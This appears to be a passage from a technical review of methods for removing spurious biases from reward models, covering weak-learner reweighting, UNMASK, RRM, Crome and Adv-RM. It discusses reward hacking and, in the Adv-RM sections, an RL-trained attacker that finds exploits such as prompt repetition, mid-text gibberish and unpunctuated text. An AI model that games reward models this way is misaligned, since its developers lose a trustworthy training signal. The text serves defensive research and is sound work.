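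Wrong labels cause a different problem, because confident mismatches with the labels look the same whether a shortcut misled the weak learner or the annotator made a mistake. If the learner is 95% confident on each of 1,000 pairs and its predictions match 950 of the labels, the 50 mismatches supply half of the initial gradient. If 30 of those 50 labels are wrong, 3% of the pairs supply 30% of the gradient, all of it in the wrong direction. Preference labels are noisy enough for this to matter, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors show.

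Some biases may not be easy to learn. Suppose a user submits a flawed proof and annotators prefer the response that praises it. A weak learner can pick up the wording of praise, but it can't distinguish praise for a flawed proof from praise for a sound one unless it can follow the proof. The part of the bias that depends on the flaw stays in the remainder, where the main reward model can learn it. If sycophancy often works like this, the method would leave the more sophisticated kinds in place and perhaps remove credit for deserved praise instead.

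### How weak is weak enough?

The weak learner's size and length of training determine which examples count as easy. When Sanh and colleagues used larger weak learners, the main model's accuracy on the misleading half of HANS rose, up to a point. With a weak learner of 41 million parameters, it reached 97%, but the main model got only 3% right on the half where word overlap was a good guide and 28% on MNLI, below the one-third expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to predict the opposite of the shortcut.

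Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger weak learner makes fewer confident errors, so the main model receives less gradient on average. The subtraction formula suggests another reason. A larger weak model can become more confident about its training examples than the true odds justify. The remainder after subtraction is then negative, and the main model fits it by penalizing a pattern that was partly right.

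I don't see a safe way to choose the weak learner's size when the bias is unnamed. A developer could pick the weak learner that does best on a test where the shortcut fails, but somebody has to know the shortcut to build that test. Accuracy on ordinary data is no substitute, because in these experiments it fell as resistance to the shortcut improved. Utama and colleagues stop the weak learner early instead, but then the developer has to choose how many examples to show it.

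### Trials on preference data

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to reward models. They trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters together with a "bias-only expert" with 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input so that it would learn only coarse patterns. The design does not refer to length, although length was the bias they wanted to remove and the one they measured.

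The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA. Human judges gave the new policy a win rate of 57.5% against one trained with an ordinary reward model, counting ties as half a win.

The accuracies are harder to reconcile with the idea of a weak learner. In the comparison on BLOOMZ, the bias-only expert correctly predicted about 66.7% of the preference labels, and the main reward model between 67.1% and 67.5%. Either almost everything these models could learn from the labels was a shortcut, or the bias-only expert had also learned a good deal about quality, in which case the method also reduced the credit given to quality. Accuracy on these labels can't show which explanation is right.

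Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. Their stand-in for the shortcuts is a second reward model of the same size that doesn't get the image. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is its loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}$ that of the main reward model, the pair gets the weight

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

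When the main reward model assigns a 50% probability to each response in a pair, the pair has a weight of 0.07 if the text-only model picks the right response with 95% confidence, and 0.81 if it picks the wrong one with the same confidence.

On test data from the same source, the text-only model came within 1.2 points of the full model's accuracy on average. In one dataset, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted, and the text-only model recognized 99.5% of them without any image. Balancing answer lengths barely reduced its accuracy, so it must have relied on other patterns in the text. With the new weights, average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on data from the same source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

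This is the best result for a stand-in of this kind on preference pairs, and nobody had to list the patterns in the text. But the researchers did have to name the family, namely everything that a model can predict without looking at the image. They limited the stand-in's input and not its capacity, which makes sense when the question is about a picture. Text-only reward models have no part of the input that is so clearly illegitimate to use alone. (One could hide the prompt and show only the response, but that would find only biases that don't depend on the prompt.)

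A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that tried a general weak learner, limited only in capacity or training, on preference pairs. Research continues in text classification, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tests the technique on its original task, natural language inference, and notes the overhead of keeping a second model.

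Newer work on reward models also reweights the pairs, but gets the weights from other sources. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the responses in ways meant to preserve their meaning, then gives less weight to pairs where the score gap shifts or the preference flips. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how strongly each training pair affects the loss on different parts of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, then computes weights that should move those losses in a chosen direction. Someone has to choose the edits for the first method and the benchmark for the second.

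### Finding the shortcuts and testing them

A weak learner doesn't identify the features it used, so nobody can check whether they were spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead has a language model propose explicit shortcuts, then tests whether a classifier depends on them.

GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text. After removing duplicates and repairing faulty code, the procedure keeps the patterns that occur with a label more often than chance would explain, both in one part of the data and in a second part held back for confirmation. On MNLI, 625 suggestions shrank to 172 distinct patterns, and the researchers kept the top ten. These included word overlap and negation, the two shortcuts found using TinyBERT.

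Next, GPT-4o edits an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. The shortcut counts as verified if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, depended on six. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

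The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "no" or "never" in the hypothesis, had the strongest link to its label but failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it, because the average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as for some verified patterns, and there were only 27 edited examples.

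For the repair, the code sorts the training data into groups by pattern and label, and several existing methods use those groups. For BERT on HANS, the best result came from a product of experts whose weak model had access only to the discovered patterns. It raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Giving more weight to the examples an ordinary model got wrong, without naming any pattern, raised BERT's accuracy to 58.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 72.5%. Knowing the shortcuts therefore helped in this comparison.

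BERT's accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. An earlier method had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. The discovered patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities in those labels, missing "male" and "female".

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the easy features are legitimate. It found ten strongly predictive patterns in each of two datasets, mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none passed. The classifier may well use such words, but the edits had to leave the review just as positive or negative, so the classifier could still infer the sentiment from the rest of the text. The instruction to preserve the label therefore protects the legitimate features, and it works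 because a language model can tell a positive review from a negative one. For preference pairs, the equivalent instruction would be to keep the better response better, which requires a trustworthy judge of quality.

Even with that instruction, a verified feature isn't necessarily spurious. On CivilComments, the edits with the largest effect removed terms such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. Many people would call those words a sign of toxicity, not a shortcut.

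On preference data, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery steps, using the reward model benchmark RewardBench2, and did not test or repair any reward model. In one subset, responses with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points were associated with the rejected label, the opposite of the usual preference for length and lists. In the safety subset, the strongest pattern was a refusal phrase in response to a request for personal information, which was associated with the chosen label. A good reward model should probably credit such refusals. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived.

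These are correlations in a test set, so they don't establish that any reward model has the corresponding bias. The format also limits the patterns, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, because this kind of code can't express shortcuts that depend on meaning. It can count bullet points or look for the word "sorry", but when a response agrees with the user, it can't determine whether the user was right.

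## Describing what makes an answer good instead of what is spurious

A weak learner can take away credit for merits along with shortcuts, because nothing in the method describes a merit. Another approach is to describe the merits and leave the shortcuts unspecified. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives two reasons for this. Only a few attributes of an answer determine its quality, such as accuracy and relevance, while the features that don't are numerous and mostly unknown. The merits should also be stable. If other people wrote and labelled the answers, accuracy would still count in an answer's favour, but the link between bullet points and preference might disappear. (Flattery is an awkward case, since the new annotators would probably like it too.)

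The paper's method, Crome, has a language model list what makes an answer to each prompt good, then edit responses based on that list. It also uses an earlier method's technique, which needs no list.

### Answers to somebody else's question

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the part of a preference that depends on the prompt and *artifacts* that depend only on the responses, such as length or bold type. Both responses in a normal training pair are on topic, so a reward model can often predict the winner while ignoring the prompt. RRM therefore mixes responses across prompts. For each prompt, it takes the prompt's own two responses and the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts. Comparing the prompt's own responses with the four borrowed ones gives eight pairs, in which the prompt's own response is always labelled the winner, even if annotators had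 originally rejected it. Comparing the borrowed responses with one another gives six pairs, all labelled as ties.

Nobody needs to know what the artifacts are. Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones contain a list. In the eight new pairs, half of the winners and half of the losers are originally chosen responses, and the rest are originally rejected ones. Lists therefore appear in 50% of both winners and losers and don't help predict the winner. In the six ties, giving a list any credit raises the loss. The same applies to extra spaces or a phrase that nobody has noticed.

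A reward model that can detect only formatting fits the annotators' preferences best by giving lists a bonus of 0.64. Adding three ties to the training data for every original pair in which only one response has a list lowers the list's average share of wins from 65.5% to 53.9%, and the best bonus falls to 0.16.

A full reward model can read the prompt, however, and this leaves a loophole. Let $f$ be 1 for a response that fits the prompt and 0 for one that doesn't, let $q$ be quality, and let $\ell$ be 1 if there is a list. With a large enough constant $c$, the score

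$$r = f\,(c + q + 0.64\,\ell)$$

prefers on-topic responses to borrowed ones and scores all borrowed ones equally, yet keeps the whole bonus for lists wherever the response is on topic. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their added pairs eliminate the influence of artifacts, but it assumes that any such influence would contradict those pairs, and this one doesn't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* even describes something close to this outcome when it explains that ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. Whether training removes the bias or confines it to relevant answers depends on the model's inductive bias.

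Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs, and training on the added pairs as well raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They also put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in training. When the reward models later picked the best of 8 or 64 responses, some of which began with this phrase, RRM chose responses beginning with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did.

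A policy trained with RRM beat GPT-4's answers 52.5% of the time after a correction for length, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. A policy trained with ODIN, which corrects only for length, reached 48.3%, so correcting for one bias named in advance was enough to get most of that improvement. Leaving out the ties lowered RRM's figure only to 51.7%.

### One prompt through Crome

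One of Crome's training prompts is "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" The chosen response introduces a table, explains how greenhouse gases and land use cause warming, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected response has a similar table but doesn't explain how the gases cause warming, and it ends by referring to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

The *oracle*, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash), reads the question and both responses and lists five attributes that should decide quality, here accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. For each attribute, it then lists five elements that raise or lower it. For example, accuracy rises if the response explains that the gases trap heat.

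Next, the oracle rewrites the chosen response five times, making one attribute worse each time, and rewrites the rejected response five times, making one attribute better. It also checks whether each edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else. Nine of the ten edits passed for this prompt. The more concise version of the rejected response failed because it had also lost the table's header row.

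Crome makes a *neutral* pair by taking two original or edited responses to the same prompt, putting them under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. The last row below shows this with a question about two serial connection standards, taken from the researchers' own example.

| Question | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Chosen response | The same, but the gases "make the sky brighter" | First wins |
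| Global warming | Chosen response | The same text without the table | First wins |
| Global warming | Rejected response with the greenhouse effect explained | Rejected response | First wins |
| Serial connections | Chosen response | The same text without the table | Tie |

The second and fourth rows contain the same two responses. Including a table in a response earns credit when the user asked for one and no credit when it is irrelevant. A reward model made fully independent of formatting could not make this distinction.

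Neutral pairs also include edited responses because an edit rarely changes only one thing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives the example of a response that becomes longer as it becomes clearer. Training on the quality pair then rewards length as well as clarity. Labeling the same two responses a tie under an unrelated question counteracts the reward for length.

### The filter and the loss

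These steps produce about 20 new pairs for every original one. To reduce the number, the researchers train an ordinary reward model on the original data and keep only the new pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the second response, and $y$ is 1 when that response should win, 0 when it should lose and 0.5 for a tie, a pair stays if

$$|p - y| > 0.2$$

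RRM uses nearly the same rule. It keeps a tie only if the ordinary reward model gives one of two irrelevant responses a probability above 70%, which means the model is rewarding something other than answering the question. The filter therefore finds pairs where a bias has a strong effect, whether or not anyone has named it, but it discards milder cases. A bonus of 0.64 for a list produces a probability of 65.5%, which is too low unless other features favor the same response. Yet a bonus of that size was enough to make the ideal policy write lists almost every time.

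After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size. The loss adds a term for ties to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score gap between the two responses, and the researchers set $\lambda = 1$. A tied pair contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. (The published formula has the opposite sign before the second sum, which would reward a large gap between tied responses. The accompanying text says that the gap should be close to zero.)

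### Benchmarks and best-of-N selection

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on UltraFeedback, starting from the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. They tested two designs, a pairwise model that reads both responses and picks one, and the usual Bradley-Terry model that scores each response separately. reWordBench consists of RewardBench examples altered in ways that mostly preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases and typos. These are the accuracies in percent:

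| Reward model | UltraFeedback (held out) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pairwise | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM, pairwise | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome, pairwise | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Ordinary, Bradley-Terry | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM, Bradley-Terry | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome, Bradley-Terry | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome's largest gains over RRM on RewardBench were in safety (12.4 points for the pairwise model) and reasoning (7.1 points). Giving RRM 50% more data made no difference to its average, so the amount of data doesn't explain Crome's lead.

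The results on altered texts are less clear evidence of robustness, because a reward model that is better on the originals should also be better on the altered versions. From RewardBench to reWordBench, the pairwise models lost 19.8% of their accuracy with Crome, 21.5% with RRM and 21.8% with ordinary training. Crome's improvement over RRM also varied widely between alterations. The median was 5.6 points, but the improvement ranged from 28 to 51 points on three kinds of *jailbreak*, text added to a harmful request to stop a chatbot from refusing. When the alteration added the losing piece of code after the winning one, and vice versa, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM, but 20 points better with a different base model.

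On 761 RewardBench pairs in which the better response was at least 100 tokens shorter, accuracy was 63.5% for the ordinary reward model, 67.7% for RRM and 83.2% for Crome. Although nobody had named length as a bias, the oracle often names conciseness as a merit. For the global-warming prompt, it made the chosen response less concise by adding repetition, and the padded version became the rejected response in a training pair. Training on such pairs directly penalizes needless length, so the result is little evidence of how Crome handles features listed as neither biases nor merits.

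*Best-of-N selection* tests a reward model under conditions closer to training. A policy writes $N$ responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one, so a larger $N$ gives a rare exploit more chances to appear. At $N = 4$, with GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's picks beat RRM's in 28.0% of comparisons and lost in 14.1%. At $N = 32$, they won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. The ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one, which suggests that Crome's advantage persists under stronger selection but doesn't grow.

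On harmful prompts from the WildGuardTest benchmark, the responses selected using Crome were harmful in 32.2% of cases when chosen from $N = 2$ responses and 39.4% when chosen from $N = 32$. With the ordinary reward model, the rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1%. Choosing from more responses made the outcome less safe with both models, but the increase was smaller with Crome.

### What each kind of pair contributes

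The researchers also trained Crome without neutral pairs and with other kinds of neutral pair. In one variant, the oracle rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its style, and the two then count as a tie. The table gives the difference from RRM in points:

| Neutral pairs added to the quality edits | RewardBench | Difficult chat questions | reWordBench |
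|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question (Crome) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Content matched, style kept | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The quality edits alone account for most of the gain on RewardBench and all of it on altered texts. Unrelated questions add nearly 8 points on difficult chat questions but lower the reWordBench score by about a point, though they should have raised it if they train the model to ignore surface features. Matching the content worked better there, perhaps because those ties keep the original question, so the model can't learn to reward style only in relevant answers. However, matching requires the oracle to judge when two responses have equally good content.

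Accuracy on RewardBench dropped markedly when the researchers instead had the oracle edit five commonly spurious attributes, including emoji, length and formatting.

### Whose list of merits?

Crome doesn't need a list of biases, but its list of merits comes from an oracle language model that may have biases of its own. For the global-warming prompt, the oracle counts a short introductory sentence as a merit of format, although Liu and colleagues had inserted a similar sentence as an artifact. The instructions for listing the elements of each attribute also identify the response that the annotators accepted. If they accepted it because it looked thorough, the oracle may turn their bias into a criterion of quality.

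The oracle can also miss errors. The chosen response claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. In the pairs where an edit worsens completeness or clarity, the version with this mistake beats a version without it, and both edits passed the oracle's check.

Crome does more than copy the oracle's verdicts. When asked directly which response was better, Gemini scored 85.0% on RewardBench, about three points below the reward model trained on its edits. With a weaker oracle, Gemma 3, Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points. Two other language models compared the five attributes each oracle named on 50 prompts and found that between 3.5 and 3.7 overlapped on average. This suggests the lists are less arbitrary, but two oracles can also agree on a bias.

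The researchers checked whether the edits introduced new spurious features by comparing response lengths, having a language model rate sycophancy, and counting refusals of dangerous requests. The edited pairs differed less in length than the original ones, and improving a response didn't make it more sycophantic. These checks are useful, but they cover only features that someone had named in advance, so they wouldn't detect any other feature that the edits regularly introduced.

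Listing merits has the same weakness as listing biases, because the reward model may undervalue any merit left off the list. If no edit varies a merit, the model can learn to reward it only from the original labels, and the ties weaken any credit that the merit earns regardless of the prompt. Liu and colleagues warn about safety in particular, since RRM can label a safe and an unsafe response as a tie, or make an unsafe response the winner because it is on topic. Crome can restore credit for safety where the oracle lists it, and its safety scores suggest that this works. On RewardBench2, though, Crome did worse than the ordinary reward model at following precise instructions (31.9% against 33.8%) and at mathematics (61.8% against 63.9%). The oracle's general attributes may not cover what those tasks require, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

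Biases that depend on the prompt have the opposite problem. Praise for a flawed proof is irrelevant under a question about serial connections, so a reward model can give it no credit there while still rewarding it in the original conversation. The quality edits could correct this only if the oracle detects the flaw in the proof.

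## Adv-RM, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

A policy trained against a faulty reward model will find exploits without being given a list of biases or merits. Developers can therefore use reward hacking deliberately to search for the reward model's faults. They collect the exploits, add them to the training data as rejected responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Adv-RM, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, is a particularly clear example of this *search-and-retrain loop*.

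Training a policy for too long is a poor way to find the responses an attacker needs, which are bad but score high. When Bukharin and colleagues trained one for three times as many steps as gave the best results, it mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The scores from the reward model under attack don't show which responses are bad, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model to identify them.

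### The attacker's reward

Let $R_1$ be the score from the *target reward model*, the one under attack, and $R_2$ the score from the second reward model. Both are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker is a language model, initially Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

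The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to prompt $x$. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. (The paper gives the constant as −25 in a formula that already subtracts it, which would reward failed attempts. The accompanying text says that failures should always earn less.)

With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, some invented scores show what the attacker learns to write:

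| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Decent answer that the target overrates | 3 | 1 | −7 |
| Gibberish that scores low with both | −3 | −3 | −28 |
| Gibberish that scores high with the target only | 1 | −3 | 31 |

Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding the size of the gap between the two scores. But two reward models can both score a response well above average and differ only on how far above, as in the second row. The large weight on $R_2$ lowers the reward for such responses. The threshold rules out the gibberish in the third row, which would otherwise earn 27, almost as much as the real exploit, even though no policy would learn to write it because the target already scores it low.

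### Labelling exploits without annotators

Any response the attacker writes during training can become new training data. The researchers keep a response if it beats the threshold and its weighted difference, $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If those differences are normally distributed, about 2.5% of the starting model's responses would pass the second test.

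The paper calls the weighted difference a measure of uncertainty, but it mostly reflects how low the second score is. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses. With $\lambda = 10$, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of about 9.2, and the cutoff is about 18. A response that scores 1 with the target passes only if it scores below −1.7 with the second model. A response that scores 3 with the target and 0 with the second model would be an extreme case of disagreement by any ordinary measure, but the filter discards it because its weighted difference is only 3. The filter therefore tends to miss mediocre responses that the target overrates, though it is good at catching terrible ones that the target scores highly.

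To make a preference pair, the researchers label the attacker's response as rejected and an ordinary response from the starting model as chosen. The chosen response is one that the target scored above average for that prompt. Nobody reads either response to check the label. The researchers assume that a response the reward models score so differently is far from anything in the models' training data, and that such responses are probably poor.

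Bukharin and colleagues tested this premise in a synthetic setting with a *gold reward*, a score that the experiment treats as true quality. They used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a much larger reward model than the ones under test, to provide the gold reward and relabel a set of preference pairs. They then trained two reward models on the new labels, changing only the random seed that controlled the order of the data. The correlation between uncertainty and gold reward was −0.05 on the starting model's responses and −0.70 on the attacker's. Uncertainty therefore accounts for about half of the variation in gold reward among the attacker's responses and almost none of it among the starting model's.

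Part of that contrast is expected, because a correlation tends to be stronger when the data cover a wider range. The paper also uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and the weighted difference, so it is unclear which one the −0.05 refers to. If it refers to the weighted difference, the second reward model's score barely tracked the gold reward on ordinary responses, which would be a more basic problem. Either way, a very large value is a useful sign of an exploit in this setting, but a small one isn't.

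The finding counts against the alternative of subtracting uncertainty from the reward while the policy trains. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested a version that subtracts the standard deviation of several reward models' scores from their average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes shrinking the reward in proportion to its uncertainty. If uncertainty is almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses, such a penalty mostly adds noise to their rewards. But the 2026 method also includes uncertainty about people's preferences, which the two correlations don't cover.

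### Attacks on four reward models

In the synthetic setting, an attack is a strict success if the target scores the response above the average for ordinary responses, but the response's gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below their average. The attacker wrote four responses to each of 128 prompts, and the researchers kept the one with the largest weighted difference for each prompt. The strict success rate was 92.9% on training prompts and 100% on new ones, compared with 2.9% and 1.3% for the overtrained policy. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never achieved a strict success, even with dozens of attempts per prompt.

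The attacker works just as well on new prompts, so it must have learned general ways of writing that fool the target rather than a separate trick for each prompt. This makes the attack easy to repeat, but it also makes many of the attacker's responses alike.

Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the filter, the success rate on training prompts fell from 92.9% to 73.3%. With equal weights on the two reward models, the rate was 16.4%, and without the threshold it was zero.

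Next they attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. There is no gold reward for these, so an attack counts as successful if the target prefers the attacker's response and a judge prefers the other one. Four people judged 50 samples for each attack method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also served as *LLM judges*, which means that they were asked which response was better, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same when the responses changed places. The table shows success rates in percent:

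| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Best other attack, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

With 50 samples, the human figures for the two Nemotron models have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The gap between Adv-RM and the other attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

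Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. The search found the punctuation bias without a list of likely biases. Few people would have put it on such a list, since the familiar biases concern text that looks more polished than it is.

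None of the exploits transferred between the two Nemotron models. This is weak evidence that every reward model has its own faults, because Llama-Nemotron 70B was the second reward model in the attack on Nemotron 340B. That attacker lost reward for anything that also scored well with the 70B model, so the exploits it found were unlikely to work on it.

In the table, Llama 405B judged only 24% of the attacks successful, while people judged 83% of them successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may fool LLM judges too. If so, a developer who relied on this judge to label the responses would have missed most of the exploits. People preferred the attacker's response or found the two about equally good in 17% of the pairs, so automatically labeling the attacker's response as worse would produce wrong or arbitrary labels at about that rate.

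### What retraining changed

For retraining, the researchers used smaller reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they trained a new attacker against it, added what that attacker found to the data, and retrained. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

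In the synthetic setting, policies did best when the reward model had trained on around 1,000 added adversarial pairs, and adding more pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues think the reward model overfits to the attacker's responses because they are too similar to one another.

The main benefit appeared in policies trained on the repaired reward models. In experiments with human preference data, assessed by LLM judges and the 70B reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble (several reward models whose scores are combined) or with RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts. RRM came closest, and the two methods could be used together. In the synthetic setting, where the gold reward measures the policy's quality, Adv-RM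 raised the peak only slightly. It mostly delays or prevents the decline that follows. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from it, but the peak is hard to recognize without a gold reward.

Little of this shows up in RewardBench scores. The overall score rose from 83.29 to 83.99, with a gain of 2.9 points on difficult chat questions and a loss of 1.1 on easy ones. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose among reward model checkpoints during training, so even the small overall gain isn't an independent result.

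All this took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, which spends 32 on the reward model and 192 on the policy. At those rates, three reward models, two attackers and a final policy add up to 672, which leaves no time for training the second reward model. Most of the extra hours go to the attackers, each of which takes as long to train as a full policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which applies a similar idea to models that score individual steps of reasoning, also lists the compute needed for training as a limitation.

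*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that training on attacks helps the policy. Policies trained with its hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their answers. But the paper also reports that the usual forms of such training often fail to protect against other kinds of attack. So when Adv-RM stopped succeeding after two rounds, that showed only that this attacker, with this second reward model, found nothing more. It is still unclear whether repeated rounds converge on a sound reward model.

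### Faults that both reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a poor response if all the reward models score it high. A little algebra shows that the problem is worse than an occasional miss. Write each score as the true quality $q$, plus an error $c$ that the two reward models share, plus an error of its own:

$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2$$

The attacker's reward above the threshold is then

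$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

If $\lambda = 1$, quality drops out and the attacker gains nothing by finding poor responses, which fits the drop to 16.4% with equal weights. If $\lambda = 10$, the first term is $-9(q + c)$. The attacker gains 9 points for every point of quality it gives up, but it also loses 9 for every point of undeserved credit that both models give, so it learns to avoid shared faults. An answer full of needless lists that scores 2 with both reward models would earn −18, the same as the good answer in the table.

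The last term creates a different problem, because it gives the attacker 10 points for every point by which the second model underrates a response. Suppose the second model wrongly gives low scores to very short answers. The attacker can then collect its reward by writing good short answers, the filter will pass them, and retraining will teach the target to penalize them too. This can't have happened often in the synthetic setting, where nearly all the selected responses were poor as measured by the gold reward. With real reward models, it could explain some of the attacks that human judges didn't count as successes.

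Adding more reward models doesn't remove the blind spot. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores of any number of judges fit more than one account of quality. Adding credit for any feature of the responses to the true quality, and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error, leaves all the scores and all the disagreements between judges unchanged. If every judge gives extra credit to long answers, their scores alone can't show whether long answers are better or all the judges are wrong. Settling that requires outside evidence of quality, such as a human judgement or a check of the answer to a mathematical problem.

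Reward models commonly share faults of this kind. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from different random seeds, turned each into a reward model, and trained policies on each reward model and on an ensemble that averaged their rewards. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the responses from the policies trained on the ensemble and on three of the five reward models. For summaries, training on the ensemble doubled both the length and the amount of copying from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from their training data, so their agreement on such responses doesn't show that they are right. This weakens the premise behind Adv-RM's labels, because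 unusual responses don't always cause disagreement, even if strong disagreement may well mean that a response is unusual.

The choice of the second reward model therefore matters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the responses a reward model scored highest kept more of their high scores with models that shared its pretraining than with models that didn't. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these shared tendencies to the underlying language models. When the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Llama tend to give higher scores to words such as "Freedom", and those built on Gemma to words such as "Love". The difference appears even when the preference data and training procedure are identical.

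In Adv-RM's synthetic setting, the two reward models had the same base model and were trained on the same data in a different order, so they would share any bias from either source, and the attacker would have difficulty finding it. The high success rate there shows only that the models had enough unshared faults to exploit. The attack on the Skywork model used a target built on Gemma and a second model built on Llama, and it had the highest success rate of the three attacks. This is consistent with different base models helping the attacker, but the three targets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

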